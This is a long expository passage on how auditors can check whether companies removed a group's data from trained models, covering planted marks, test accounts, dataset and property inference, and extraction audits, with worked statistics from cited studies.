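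The 2020 paper *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* turned planted records into a test of deletion. Its scheme, later named Athena, lets ordinary users check a company that trains a classifier on data they supply. Take a program that learns to recognise handwritten digits from its users' images:

1. A user picks four pixels and one digit at random, say 7, and tells nobody.
2. In half of their images, the user sets those four pixels to a fixed value and labels the image as a 7 whatever it shows. They send all their images to the company.
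3. The company trains its model, which learns that this pattern of pixels means 7.
4. The user asks the company to delete their data.
5. After the company claims to have done so, the user sends the model 30 new images carrying the pattern and counts how many it labels as a 7.

In the experiment with handwritten characters, 5% of the users marked their data. A model that had trained on a user's images gave the secret label to 95.6% of that user's marked test images, and a model that had not did so for 11%. Out of 30 marked test images, an honest company's model would give the secret label to about three, and a dishonest company's to about 29. If the user accuses the company only when ten or more get the secret label, the chance of accusing an honest company is less than 1 in 1,000, and the chance of missing a dishonest one is about 3 in 10 sextillion.

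A company could try to remove the marks without deleting the data. When the experimenters applied a published method for finding and erasing such patterns, the model still gave the secret label to 67% of the marked images. With the same 30 queries, the chance of failing to detect that the company had kept the data rose to only about 5 in 100,000.

The calculation treats the 30 queries as independent, but all of them carry the same four pixels. If an honest company's model classifies images with that pattern as 7s, it will probably do so for most of the 30, and the user will make a false accusation. The researchers suggest that users estimate the normal rate by trying another random pattern that they never submitted. Trying a thousand patterns and seeing where the real one ranks would be safer, because the k/N limit would then apply.

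Athena has other limits. Users must control both the images and the labels they submit, so it suits a company that collects labelled examples better than one that records conversations. The company must not be able to tell which customer is running the test, or it could give that customer answers from a clean model. Users should test soon after asking for deletion, since further training can overwrite the marks. A clean result covers only the model they queried, not other models or stored copies.

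### Test accounts for a whole group

Athena lets a user check whether one person's data are gone. A regulator checking a removal order wants to know what share of the whole group's data is still in use, and it can estimate this by planting records across many accounts.

Suppose a regulator suspects that the voice-assistant company will one day have to remove children's recordings. The regulator opens 300 accounts, each registered to a child. For each account, its staff generate 30,000 recordings of a synthetic child's voice, each asking for a different invented song. They pick one at random, play it to the speaker and hold back the rest. After the company claims to have removed the children's data, the regulator tests the new model and counts a hit whenever the played recording ranks first among its 30,000.

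The list has to be this long because the regulator runs 300 tests. If each test had a 1% false positive rate, an honest company would expect three false hits and have about a 95% chance of at least one. With a rate of 1 in 30,000, the chance of any false hit is at most 1%, so a single hit is strong evidence that the company used recordings it should have removed.

If the test finds no hits, the regulator can divide the 3/n bound from the first section by the detection rate. For example, if the test detects 90% of the accounts whose recordings remain in the training data, the bound is 3/(300 × 0.9). The regulator can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.1% of the children's accounts remain, provided the company treated the test accounts like real ones.

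The 90% is an optimistic assumption. In the OLMo experiment from the previous section, the test detected 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on once, even with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 300 clean accounts would show only that at most about 26% remain. Training on eight copies of each document raised detection to 79%, so the regulator could have each test account ask for its invented song many times. Repeating the request is a fair way to increase the test's power, since the company keeps or deletes an account as a whole. It won't work if the company discards repeated recordings before training, as many developers do with text.

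The regulator can measure the detection rate by testing the old model, which should contain all 300 accounts. Better still, it can plant records in another 300 accounts registered to adults, whose data the order allows the company to keep. If the test then detects 90% of the adult accounts in the new model and none of the children's, that supports the 90% used in the calculation. If it detects none of either, the test doesn't work on this model, and the clean result is no evidence that the children's data is gone.

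The harder condition is that the company must treat planted records like real ones. A dishonest company could look for accounts that opened in the same week and only request songs that don't exist, then delete those with special care. The regulator can make the planted accounts harder to spot by opening them over several years and mixing in ordinary requests. An honest company can fail the condition too. The test accounts in the example carry a child's date of birth, which makes them the easiest children's accounts to find. If a fifth of the real children use accounts registered to adults, the company could delete every account registered to a child, produce no hits, and still have that fifth of the group in its training data.

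To cover these children, the regulator would have to register some test accounts to adults and use them with a synthetic child's voice. It would also need to know how common such accounts are among real users, a problem nobody could solve for Clearview's faces. Without that figure, it can report a bound for each kind of account but not for the group as a whole.

All of this has to happen before the company collects the data, but most removal orders come after a model has been trained, when it's too late to plant anything. A regulator would have to guess which products will later cause trouble, or routinely open test accounts with every large provider.

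Some data can be tested without planting records in it, because it already contains strings that can serve the same purpose. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, point out that code and technical forums are full of strings that a computer generated at random or nearly so, such as shortened web links and the long codes that identify files. Anyone who knows the format can generate as many alternatives as they like for comparison. The researchers took 100 such strings from a collection of text, generated 127 alternatives for each, and tested whether the model ranked the real ones unusually high. Across four language models with between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, the test correctly identified every collection that the models had trained on and raised no false alarms on the collections they hadn't.

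The alternative codes must have exactly the same format as the real ones. When the researchers deliberately generated codes that differed in details such as capital letters, the test produced false positives. As with Harry Potter, a model could also learn a code without training on the collection under test, because a code that identifies a popular file may appear on thousands of pages.

Natural identifiers would help an auditor whose group is, say, one country's programmers, but most children's recordings and family photographs contain no random strings. A company's customer records often do, such as account or order numbers, but those are useful only if the company left them in its training text.

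## Does testing a whole group at once work better?

Most records covered by removal orders contain no planted or random strings, so an auditor has only the faint traces that ordinary records leave in a model. Pooling many of these traces gives stronger evidence. Because an order concerns a group, the auditor only needs to show that the group's records, taken together, look more like training data than they should, without working out which ones the company used.

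Suppose a test gives each recording a score. Recordings that the voice assistant's model never trained on have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Recordings it trained on have an average of 0.36 and the same standard deviation. The two bell curves overlap so much that the AUC is only 0.6, and a verdict on any one recording would be little better than a guess.

If the auditor averages the scores of 100 recordings, and the scores are independent, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √100, from 1 to 0.1, but the gap of 0.36 stays the same. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 0.18, the auditor would misjudge a fully used or a fully unused collection less than 4% of the time.

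Pooling is this effective only if the company kept everything. If it removed nine recordings in ten, the average rises by just 0.036.

### Early tests on whole collections

Researchers call a pooled test of this kind dataset inference. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*. The tester needs a suspect collection and a second collection from the same source that the developer cannot have seen. They compute 52 membership scores for each text and use half of each collection to learn which scores separate the two collections. They then combine the useful scores into one number and compare the collections' averages on the other half, with up to 1,000 texts from each collection.

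The researchers tried this on Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, using 20 kinds of text. The test detected the training collection for all 20 kinds, with p-values below 0.1, and raised no false alarms when neither collection had been in the training data. For more than half of them, about 100 texts were enough to detect it.

Those suspect collections consisted entirely of training texts, unlike a group's data after a partial removal. In *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of dataset inference and a watermarking method on image classifiers that had trained on part of a collection. Both methods failed to detect use of a small share of the collection. They were also inconsistent, and could detect use when half of the collection was in the training data but miss it when 60% was.

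A negative result from dataset inference does not clear the developer. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) treats it as inconclusive.

The method in *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) works on models that don't reveal probabilities. The tester trains the model further on part of the suspect collection and measures how much its outputs change, because the change is larger for data the model has trained on before. To check a removal order this way, an auditor would have to train a copy of the model on the records the company was told to remove.

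*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test of whether a developer fine-tuned a model on any of one person's data. The tester needs a similar model that never trained on that person's data, along with some of the person's writing. The writing doesn't have to include the texts the developer used, because one person's texts tend to resemble each other. If a company had deleted children's voice recordings, an auditor could therefore ask the families for new ones, though these may resemble the old ones less because children's voices change as they grow.

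### From passages to a collection

The most complete version of pooling so far comes from Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November. Their framework tests a single document, tests a collection, and lists the suspicious documents in it. It needs the probabilities that the model gives to each token, but not the model's parameters. It works as follows:

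1. Split each document into passages and compute several membership scores for each, such as how predictable the model finds the passage overall and how predictable it finds the least expected tokens.
2. Take a small set of documents known to be members or non-members, and use them to learn the best way to combine these scores into one.
3. Compare each passage's combined score with those of passages from known non-members. This gives the passage a p-value, which is small if few unused passages look as much like training data.
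4. Convert each p-value p to cot(πp), the cotangent of π times p, and average the results over the document. This is the document's score.
5. Compare the document's score with those of a separate calibration set of non-members, which gives a p-value for the whole document.
6. To test a collection, compare the spread of its document scores with the spread in the calibration set.
7. To list suspicious documents, apply the procedure for limiting false discoveries described in the previous section to the documents' p-values.

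The conversion in step 4, known as the Cauchy combination, keeps a few passages with strong evidence from being averaged out in a long document. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, and a p-value of 0.001 becomes about 318. Suppose a paper has eight passages, one with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5. The average p-value is 0.44, which is unremarkable, but the Cauchy score is about 40. The researchers cap extreme values so that no single passage has unlimited weight.

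Step 6 uses a quantity called the energy distance. Let U and U′ be the scores of two documents drawn at random from the collection, and V and V′ the scores of two drawn from the calibration set. The distance is

2 × average of |U − V| − average of |U − U′| − average of |V − V′|

The distance between the two sets of scores is zero only if they have the same distribution, so it can detect a change in the scores' spread as well as their average. To see whether the observed distance is unusually large, the tester pools all the documents, randomly splits them into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance, repeating this many times. The collection's p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

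Niu and colleagues ran all three parts of the framework on one case of pre-training (the initial training on a huge body of text) and two cases of fine-tuning. In a fourth case, on books in pre-training data, they ran only the test for single documents. The collection tests had a 5% false positive rate. For each setting, they drew 1,000 collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents.

| Documents | Model | AUC for one document | Power for one document at a 1% false positive rate | Collections flagged when half their documents were used | Share of the used documents listed in those collections |
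|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pre-training | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 0.755 | 15.6% | about 75% with 30 papers, 100% with 100 | under 10% |
| Cosmopedia, synthetic educational text, ten passes of fine-tuning | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.848 | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Patients' questions with doctors' answers, two passes of fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.970 | 53.5% | 100% at every size | about 75% |

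The benefit of pooling is clearest for the scientific papers. The test misses about 84% of them when it checks them one at a time, but it flags nearly every collection of 100 papers when the developer used 50 of them. It cannot reliably identify which papers were used. Even when the model had trained on every paper in a collection, the test listed only 11% to 13% of them as suspicious. This would frustrate someone suing over a particular paper, but a regulator checking a removal order mostly needs a result for the group.

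The results were much stronger on the medical records. The new test had a power of 53.5% for a single record, compared with 29.3% for the best earlier test at the same false positive rate. When most of a collection had been used, the list contained more than 90% of the used records, and fewer than 10% of the records on it had not been used.

The test was weak in the case most like a provider that had mostly obeyed a removal order. When only 10% of a Cosmopedia collection had been used, it flagged 9.1% to 26.2% of collections, depending on their size, while an honest provider would be flagged 5% of the time. A provider that had removed 90% of the documents would therefore pass about 74% to 91% of such audits.

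### Why a nearly obeyed order is hard to check

A larger sample would help, and a short calculation shows how much larger it has to be. Let d be the gap between the average scores of used and unused records, in standard deviations. In the opening example, d is 0.36. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, d can be calculated from the AUC:

d = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction AUC of the area under the curve to its left. For an AUC of 0.6, z(AUC) is 0.253 and d is 0.36.

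Suppose the auditor tests m records drawn at random from the group's original records, and a fraction f of them are still in the training data. This f is the residual share. The average score of the sample is then f × d instead of 0. The average of m independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√m. Dividing the shift by this standard deviation gives the strength of the pooled signal:

signal = f × d × √m

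For a false positive rate of 5%, the auditor flags the company when the average is more than 1.645 of these standard deviations above 0. To flag a company that kept data 95% of the time, its expected average has to be a further 1.645 above the cut-off. The signal must therefore be at least 3.29, so

m = (3.29 / (f × d))²

With a d of 0.36, the auditor needs about 85 records if the company kept everything. Because f is squared, the auditor needs 100 times as many records when the remaining share is one-tenth as large, so about 8,500 if 10% remains and 850,000 if 1% remains. The table also gives the figures implied by the three AUCs from Niu and colleagues.

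| Test | AUC for one record | d | Records needed if all remain | If 10% remain | If 1% remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 0.600 | 0.36 | 85 | 8,500 | 850,000 |
| Scientific papers | 0.755 | 0.98 | 12 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| Cosmopedia | 0.848 | 1.45 | 6 | 510 | 51,000 |
| Medical records | 0.970 | 2.66 | 2 | 150 | 15,000 |

The formula agrees well with the experiments. The energy distance responds to differences in either direction, so the matching cut-off is 1.96 instead of 1.645. With that cut-off, the formula predicts a power of 76% for 30 scientific papers of which half were used, and Niu and colleagues found about 75%. For Cosmopedia collections with 10% used, it predicts 12% with 30 documents and 31% with 100, slightly more than the measured 9.1% to 26.2%.

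Checking the training data directly takes far fewer recordings than testing the model. If the company still has an index of the children's recordings and hands over its real training data, 300 random lookups will detect a 1% residual share 95% of the time. The model test in the first row needs about 2,800 times as many recordings to do the same.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that tend to favour the auditor:

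- The auditor knows the average score of unused records exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from a calibration set the same size as the sample, both sets need to be twice as large as the table says.
- The scores are independent. Recordings from one home share a microphone and an accent, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the auditor took 100 recordings from each child, and the scores of one child's recordings had a correlation of just 0.05, the auditor would need about six times as many recordings.
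- The records that remain are as easy to detect as the rest. The ones an age classifier missed may well be harder, which would make d smaller for exactly the records that matter.
- The auditor has the records. After a deletion order, the company should not have them, and few regulators will be holding 850,000 children's recordings.

Small groups also limit the test because the auditor cannot test more records than the group had. For a group with 10,000 records and a d of 0.36, even testing every record reaches 95% power only if at least 9% of them remain.

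The table can overstate how many records an auditor needs. Averaging works best when every used record gains a little, but counting flagged records is more efficient when a few used records stand out sharply. On the medical records, the single-record test flags 53.5% of used records and 1% of unused ones. By a similar calculation, an auditor who counted flags would need about 4,900 records to detect a 1% residual share, instead of 15,000 with averaging. But the leftover records would raise the share flagged only from 1% to about 1.5%, so the auditor would have to know the false positive rate very precisely.

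### A small mismatch can swamp the signal

If the auditor collects 850,000 recordings and 1% of the group's data remains, the auditor is looking for a shift of 0.0036 standard deviations in the average score. That shift has to come from training and not from any other difference between the group's recordings and the calibration set.

If the calibration recordings are slightly harder to transcribe, perhaps because they include a few more toddlers, their scores will be slightly lower. A difference of only 0.0036 would give an AUC of 0.501 between the two sets when the model had trained on neither, yet an honest company would fail the audit 95% of the time. If the calibration recordings were easier by the same amount, the difference would cancel out the effect of keeping 1% of the data, and a company that had kept that much would pass 95% of the time.

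Testing more records doesn't help, because it reduces random error but not the mismatch. With a larger sample, a smaller mismatch is enough to make an honest company fail the test.

Real mismatches can be far larger than this. Maini and colleagues compared two sets of Wikipedia text that Pythia had never trained on, one held out by its developers and one from pages written after 2023. A published membership test separated them with an AUC of 0.7, apparently because the later pages covered newer subjects. That AUC corresponds to a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations, 200 times the signal the auditor is looking for.

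Niu and colleagues' guarantee holds if the calibration records are interchangeable with the unused records under test, a condition the previous section discussed. Otherwise, under their bound, the false positive rate can rise by at most δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and ideal distributions of the scores give to any event.

This guarantee can be weak for a large group, because δ describes all the scores together. In the example above, δ would be about 0.0014 for a single recording, which is harmless, but about 0.9 for the average of 850,000 recordings. The false positive rate is then guaranteed only to be no higher than 95%.

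Niu and colleagues also tried a mismatched calibration set on the medical records, changing only its mix of long and short answers. With mostly long answers, the procedure listed more of the used records but also more unused ones. When 10% of the records under test had been used, the share of unused records on the list exceeded the 10% limit that the procedure was supposed to enforce.

In their main experiments, the papers and medical records came with held-out sets from the same source, which is close to the best case.

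### Estimating how much remains

A regulator may prefer an estimate of the residual share to a yes or no, since an order could then allow, say, 1%. Tong and colleagues get one by correcting the results of a single-record test for its known errors:

estimated share = (share of records flagged − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

The auditor from the previous section tested 10,000 records with a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 15%, and got 114 flags. The formula gives (1.14% − 1%) / (15% − 1%) = 1%, which is the correct share, since the provider had kept 100 of the 10,000 records.

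But random variation in the number of flags alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. An error in the assumed false positive rate would also distort it. If the rate were really 1.2%, a provider that had removed everything would get about 120 flags, and the auditor would estimate that 1.4% remained.

Tong and colleagues tested their method mainly on small image classifiers, varying the share of a group's data used in training from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. The average error stayed below 10 percentage points for every share, even with one reference model. That is accurate enough for a copyright dispute about whether a developer used a third of a library or all of it, but not for checking whether a developer fully obeyed a deletion order or kept using 5% of the data. Tong and colleagues also argue that no method can guarantee an error proportional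 to the true share, so an auditor cannot expect the error to shrink as the remaining share does.

Their method requires a reference model that resembles the provider's. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) avoid both reference models and known non-members in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*. They have an image generator redraw each suspect image and treat the redrawn versions as images the tested model never trained on.

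Redrawing leaves faint artefacts, which could be mistaken for a sign that an image is new. The researchers therefore pass the suspect images through part of the same generator, so that both sets carry similar artefacts. They also use a different type of generator from the one under test, because a model tends to predict images made by its own type unusually well.

For a test of 1,000 images, this took about 43 minutes on one graphics chip. Training a single reference model for the same generator would have taken more than 1,500 hours. One of the four statistical estimators tested had an average error of 6 to 11 percentage points on four generators and 22 points on a fifth. With real non-members, its average error was 4 to 8 points on all five.

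Most of the gain in accuracy came from increasing the sample from 100 images to between 500 and 1,000, and a sample of 2,000 was often no better, as one would expect if most of the remaining error came from a mismatch rather than chance. Łapacz and colleagues left out collections that the developer had not used at all, which is the situation after a removal order has been obeyed, on the grounds that yes-or-no tests already handle that case.

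### Property inference

Unlike the tests so far, property inference doesn't need the group's records, which an auditor may not have after a deletion. The auditor estimates from the model's behaviour what share of its training data had some attribute, such as coming from women or from children. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021), which first applied the method to image generators, suggested using it to audit fairness, for example by checking whether the training images came equally from men and women.

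In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called PropInfer to test the idea on language models. They fine-tuned three models on 6,500 patient-doctor conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% involved female patients. They tried to recover that percentage in two ways.

In the generation-based method, the tester gives the model an opening, such as a patient telling the doctor they have a medical question, and the model writes the rest. The researchers generated 2,000 texts for each of three prompts. Another AI model labelled each patient as female, male or unclear. The estimate is the share of female patients among those labelled female or male.

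The other method uses reference models and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune 35 or more reference models on similar conversations, with the share of female patients set at different levels from 20% to 80%.
2. Generate about 100,000 texts per prompt from each model and count how often each word appears.
3. Pick the words whose frequency best tracks the share of female patients. For one model, these included "her", "his" and "female".
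4. Train a small program to predict the share from the frequencies of those words, and apply it to the model under test.

The researchers also varied the fine-tuning. In chat-completion mode, the model learned to predict the whole conversation. In question-and-answer mode, it learned to predict only the doctor's reply, not the question, where patients usually reveal their gender.

| Method | Error in chat-completion mode (percentage points) | Error in question-and-answer mode (percentage points) |
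|---|---|---|
| Generation-based | 0.6 to 5.6 | 1.5 to 47 |
| Reference models with word counts | 0 to 6.7 | 6.9 to 22 |

The ranges cover three base models and three true shares, and each figure is an average over three fine-tuned models. The errors in question-and-answer mode were very large because fine-tuning had barely changed how the models wrote patients' questions. Before fine-tuning, the base models made between 63% and 68% of their invented patients female, so errors were largest when the true share was 30%, the furthest from that range.

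The reference-model method works better because the tester can see how the same base model behaves at each share. However, the tester has to know which base model the provider used. When the researchers built their reference models from a different base model, the error in question-and-answer mode rose from about 7 points to about 20.

Huang and colleagues also used the generation-based method to estimate the share of conversations about each of three medical subjects, all small parts of a set of 50,000 conversations. For mental disorders, which made up 5.1% of the set, the estimates were off by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. For digestive disorders, which made up 12.7%, they were off by 1.4 to 3.9 points.

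Childbirth made up 10.6% of the conversations, and the estimates were off by 4.6 to 8 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the base models had learned to avoid the subject. One base model mentioned it in only 0.3% of its texts before fine-tuning. If the estimates were too low, as this explanation implies, an auditor could conclude that a provider had removed most of the childbirth conversations when it had removed none.

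In the voice assistant's case, children made 2% of the recordings. An error of one or two points, which is good for these methods, would equal half or all of the children's original share. If the company had left 1% of the children's recordings in its data, they would make up only about 0.02% of the total. No method described here comes close to the precision needed to detect that.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* that post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds, can also shift the estimated share while the training data stay the same.

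### Telling "none" from "a few"

When an order requires removing all of a group's data, the question is whether any remains, which is simpler than asking what share remains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*, tested whether it is possible to tell if an image generator was trained on any images of a rare kind, such as a particular car model or person's face.

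The tester collects a few pictures of the car or person and generates 10,000 images with the model. The collected pictures need not be in the training data. A second program converts all the pictures into embeddings, so that pictures of the same car or person end up close together. The tester scores how closely the most similar generated images match the collected pictures, and sets a cut-off using generators trained for the purpose. A few very close matches suggest the model was trained on pictures of that car or person.

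| What the test looked for | Training data | Power at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A model of car | 50,000 pictures of cars, at most 0.1% of them of any one model | 17% to 89% |
| A kind of object or animal | ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories | 27% to 54% |
| A person's face | 30,000 portraits of celebrities | 2.3% to 3.7% |

The ranges cover six generators for each set of pictures. The better results for car models would be useful evidence. If an auditor thought there was an even chance that the developer had used pictures of a certain car, a clean result from a test with 89% power would lower that chance to about 10%. For faces, a clean result would leave the chance at just under 50%.

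The difference seems to depend on how distinctive the category is. The researchers found finer categories harder to detect. The AUC was 0.66 or 0.67 for individual breeds of dog and 0.68 or 0.95 for species of bird, depending on the version of the generator.

Groups in removal orders are often hard to distinguish in this sense. Pictures of 17-year-olds look much like pictures of 18-year-olds, and pictures of one country's residents can look like pictures of their neighbours. A generator trained only on adults could still produce a face that a classifier labels as 17, so a close match would not prove that the model still used any minor's picture.

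An auditor who inferred a group's presence from related features could also make the reverse mistake and accuse a provider that had deleted all of the group's records. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026), in *QuanText*, a paper on hiding the make-up of a dataset, point out that deleting every record with a sensitive attribute may leave related attributes largely unchanged. For example, if a developer deleted the records of everyone with diabetes, the ages of the remaining patients could still suggest how common diabetes had been.

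## What does it show when an extraction audit finds nothing?

The tests described so far give the auditor a score, and the auditor then has to argue about what it means. In an extraction audit, the auditor tries to get the model to output the record itself, word for word or nearly so. If a chatbot outputs a child's message, the auditor needs little more evidence that the model retains it, but an auditor who gets nothing back has learned much less.

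Extraction works only on models that generate text, pictures or sound. The voice assistant's speech model only transcribes, so suppose the company also trained a chatbot on transcripts of its customers' requests, including the children's. An auditor who has a record can type its opening words and check whether the chatbot continues with the rest. Without a record, the auditor can collect thousands of the chatbot's replies and search them for text that matches the group's data. With an image generator, the auditor generates many pictures and looks for near copies.

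*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest form of free sampling. The researchers gave GPT-J-6B, an older 6-billion-parameter language model, a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails the model had trained on. The researchers counted only addresses they found in the training data, because a model asked for an email address nearly always writes something that looks like one. An auditor would also need the group's records to check the replies.

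### How many tries, and how close a match?

The standard test, verbatim extraction, takes 100 tokens of a training record, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 38 words). The tester usually checks one reply, generated by taking the most likely token at each step. Near-verbatim extraction tolerates small differences, for example up to five tokens added, dropped or changed. Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability p that the model outputs the record when it selects tokens partly at random, as chatbots normally do.

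*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) relates that probability to the number of tries. The chance that at least one of n tries produces the record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the chatbot is given the opening words of a child's message and repeats the message once in every 10,000 replies. An auditor who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of finding it, and needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. But if a million users typed those opening words, about 100 would see the message.

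An auditor who can see token probabilities can calculate p, the chance that the model reproduces a 50-token passage exactly, without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens. If each is 90%, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The chance of a near match is harder to calculate this way, since there are more than a trillion ways to change one or two tokens out of 50. It can be estimated by sampling, but estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably can take about 100,000 replies per record.

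*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that finds the most likely near matches and adds up their probabilities, with about as much compute as generating 20 replies. The researchers tried four versions of the test on OLMo 2 32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, using passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data.

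| What counts as a match | Share extracted with one most-likely reply | Share with a probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five tokens different | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The top left figure comes from the standard test. The most sensitive version found four times as many passages but still missed more than 97% of the passages the model had trained on.

### What a match proves

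A long match is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, because a model will almost never produce one by chance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, using a novel published after Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of appearing in the model's output.

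Short matches are much weaker evidence than long ones. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of matched passages written later. When they asked for only the next 10 tokens, the model got 7.54% of the training passages right and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be good guesses. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and one of the 5,000 later ones, and that one turned out to contain text from the training data.

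A 50-token test is hard to apply to the voice assistant because a child's request is seldom that long. If a chatbot completes "play the dinosaur" with "song", that does not prove it memorized a child's request, since the word is easy to guess. A planted record containing a random number avoids this problem because even a short random number is hard to guess.

Widely copied text is the other exception. Cooper and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and the model could complete only a few famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. If the chatbot recites a nursery rhyme that a child once sang to the speaker, the rhyme probably came from somewhere else.

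Personal details can be predictable too. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models whose training data is public on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each one in training, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Most successes came from prompts that contained strong clues to the answer. A text that names John Smith and his employer makes his work email address easy to guess, and some prompts contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When the researchers excluded such prompts, the success rate fell to almost zero.

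### Most used records never come out

Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The researchers slid a 100-token window along each book and calculated the probability that a model would complete each passage exactly. The table shows, for three models, how much of two books consists of passages that the model would complete exactly with a probability of at least 1%. The developers had trained all three models on Books3.

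| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 25.48% | 0.40% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.27% | 0.34% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is a plaintiff in a copyright suit against Meta. An auditor would have been wrong to treat a nearly empty result as proof that Meta had not used his book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3.

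The result also depends on prompt length. With the standard 50-token prompts, researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, counting passages the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating. With 800-token prompts, they could extract nearly 80%. An auditor who used only the standard length would have missed most of what the model had memorised.

Some memorised text cannot be extracted, however many times the auditor tries. In the 2026 study of matched passages, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama's training data with a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations from older texts from the newer book, then found the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage. They counted passages in the older book as memorised if the model gave them a higher probability than that.

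By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 tries per passage would reliably produce only 12.3% of it word for word. For some memorised passages, the chance of producing the text on any one try was around 10^-21. An auditor making a thousand tries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage.

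Even this sensitive measure found only one passage above the threshold in a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, although the book was in the training data. The researchers state that failing to extract a text is not evidence that the developer left it out.

Failing to extract a passage is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it, as in the tests on single records. At the best extraction rate for OLMo 2 32B, 2.57%, a failure lowers the probability that the developer used the passage only from 50% to 49.3%. A long match on text found nowhere else would raise that probability to nearly 100%.

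### Records that appear only once

These models probably reproduce Harry Potter so easily because the web is full of copies and quotations. The passages of *Beloved* that seven large models had all memorised contained famous lines that many websites repeat. A family's blog post or a message to a friend may appear only once in the training data, and in the OLMo experiment described earlier, a single copy left a much fainter trace than several.

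Larger models memorise more, so an audit that finds nothing in a small model may still extract text from a larger one trained on the same data. In the study of near matches, Cooper and colleagues extracted 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and 4,324 from the largest, with 70 billion.

The models that Luo and colleagues tested gave away very few personal details. The researchers also asked for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone, and collected 20,000 replies for each type of data in each language. Very few results were real entries from the training data. This is reassuring for people whose details are in that data, but it leaves an auditor with almost nothing to find, whether or not the provider removed the group's data.

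The auditor also needs the original wording. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted models with the 200 tokens that came before email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles in English web text. Faithful translations of those prompts into Italian, Spanish, French and German still recovered some of the details, but success dropped sharply when the prompts were paraphrased, even in English. A parent who only half remembers what a child wrote would therefore probably fail to extract it from the model.

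Nazare and colleagues cite earlier research in which a fact that unlearning had removed in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese. An auditor who prompts only in the language the provider used for its own checks could miss facts that survive in another language. This matters for orders about the residents of one country, many of whom write in more than one language.

### What zero hits put a limit on

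Suppose the auditor still has the openings of 3,000 children's messages, drawn at random from those the company once held, and prompting the chatbot with them never produces the rest of a message. By the 3/n bound, such prompts would extract at most 0.1% of all the children's messages. The bound applies only to the success rate of the prompts, and it would hold even if the company had trained on every message and the chatbot had memorised none.

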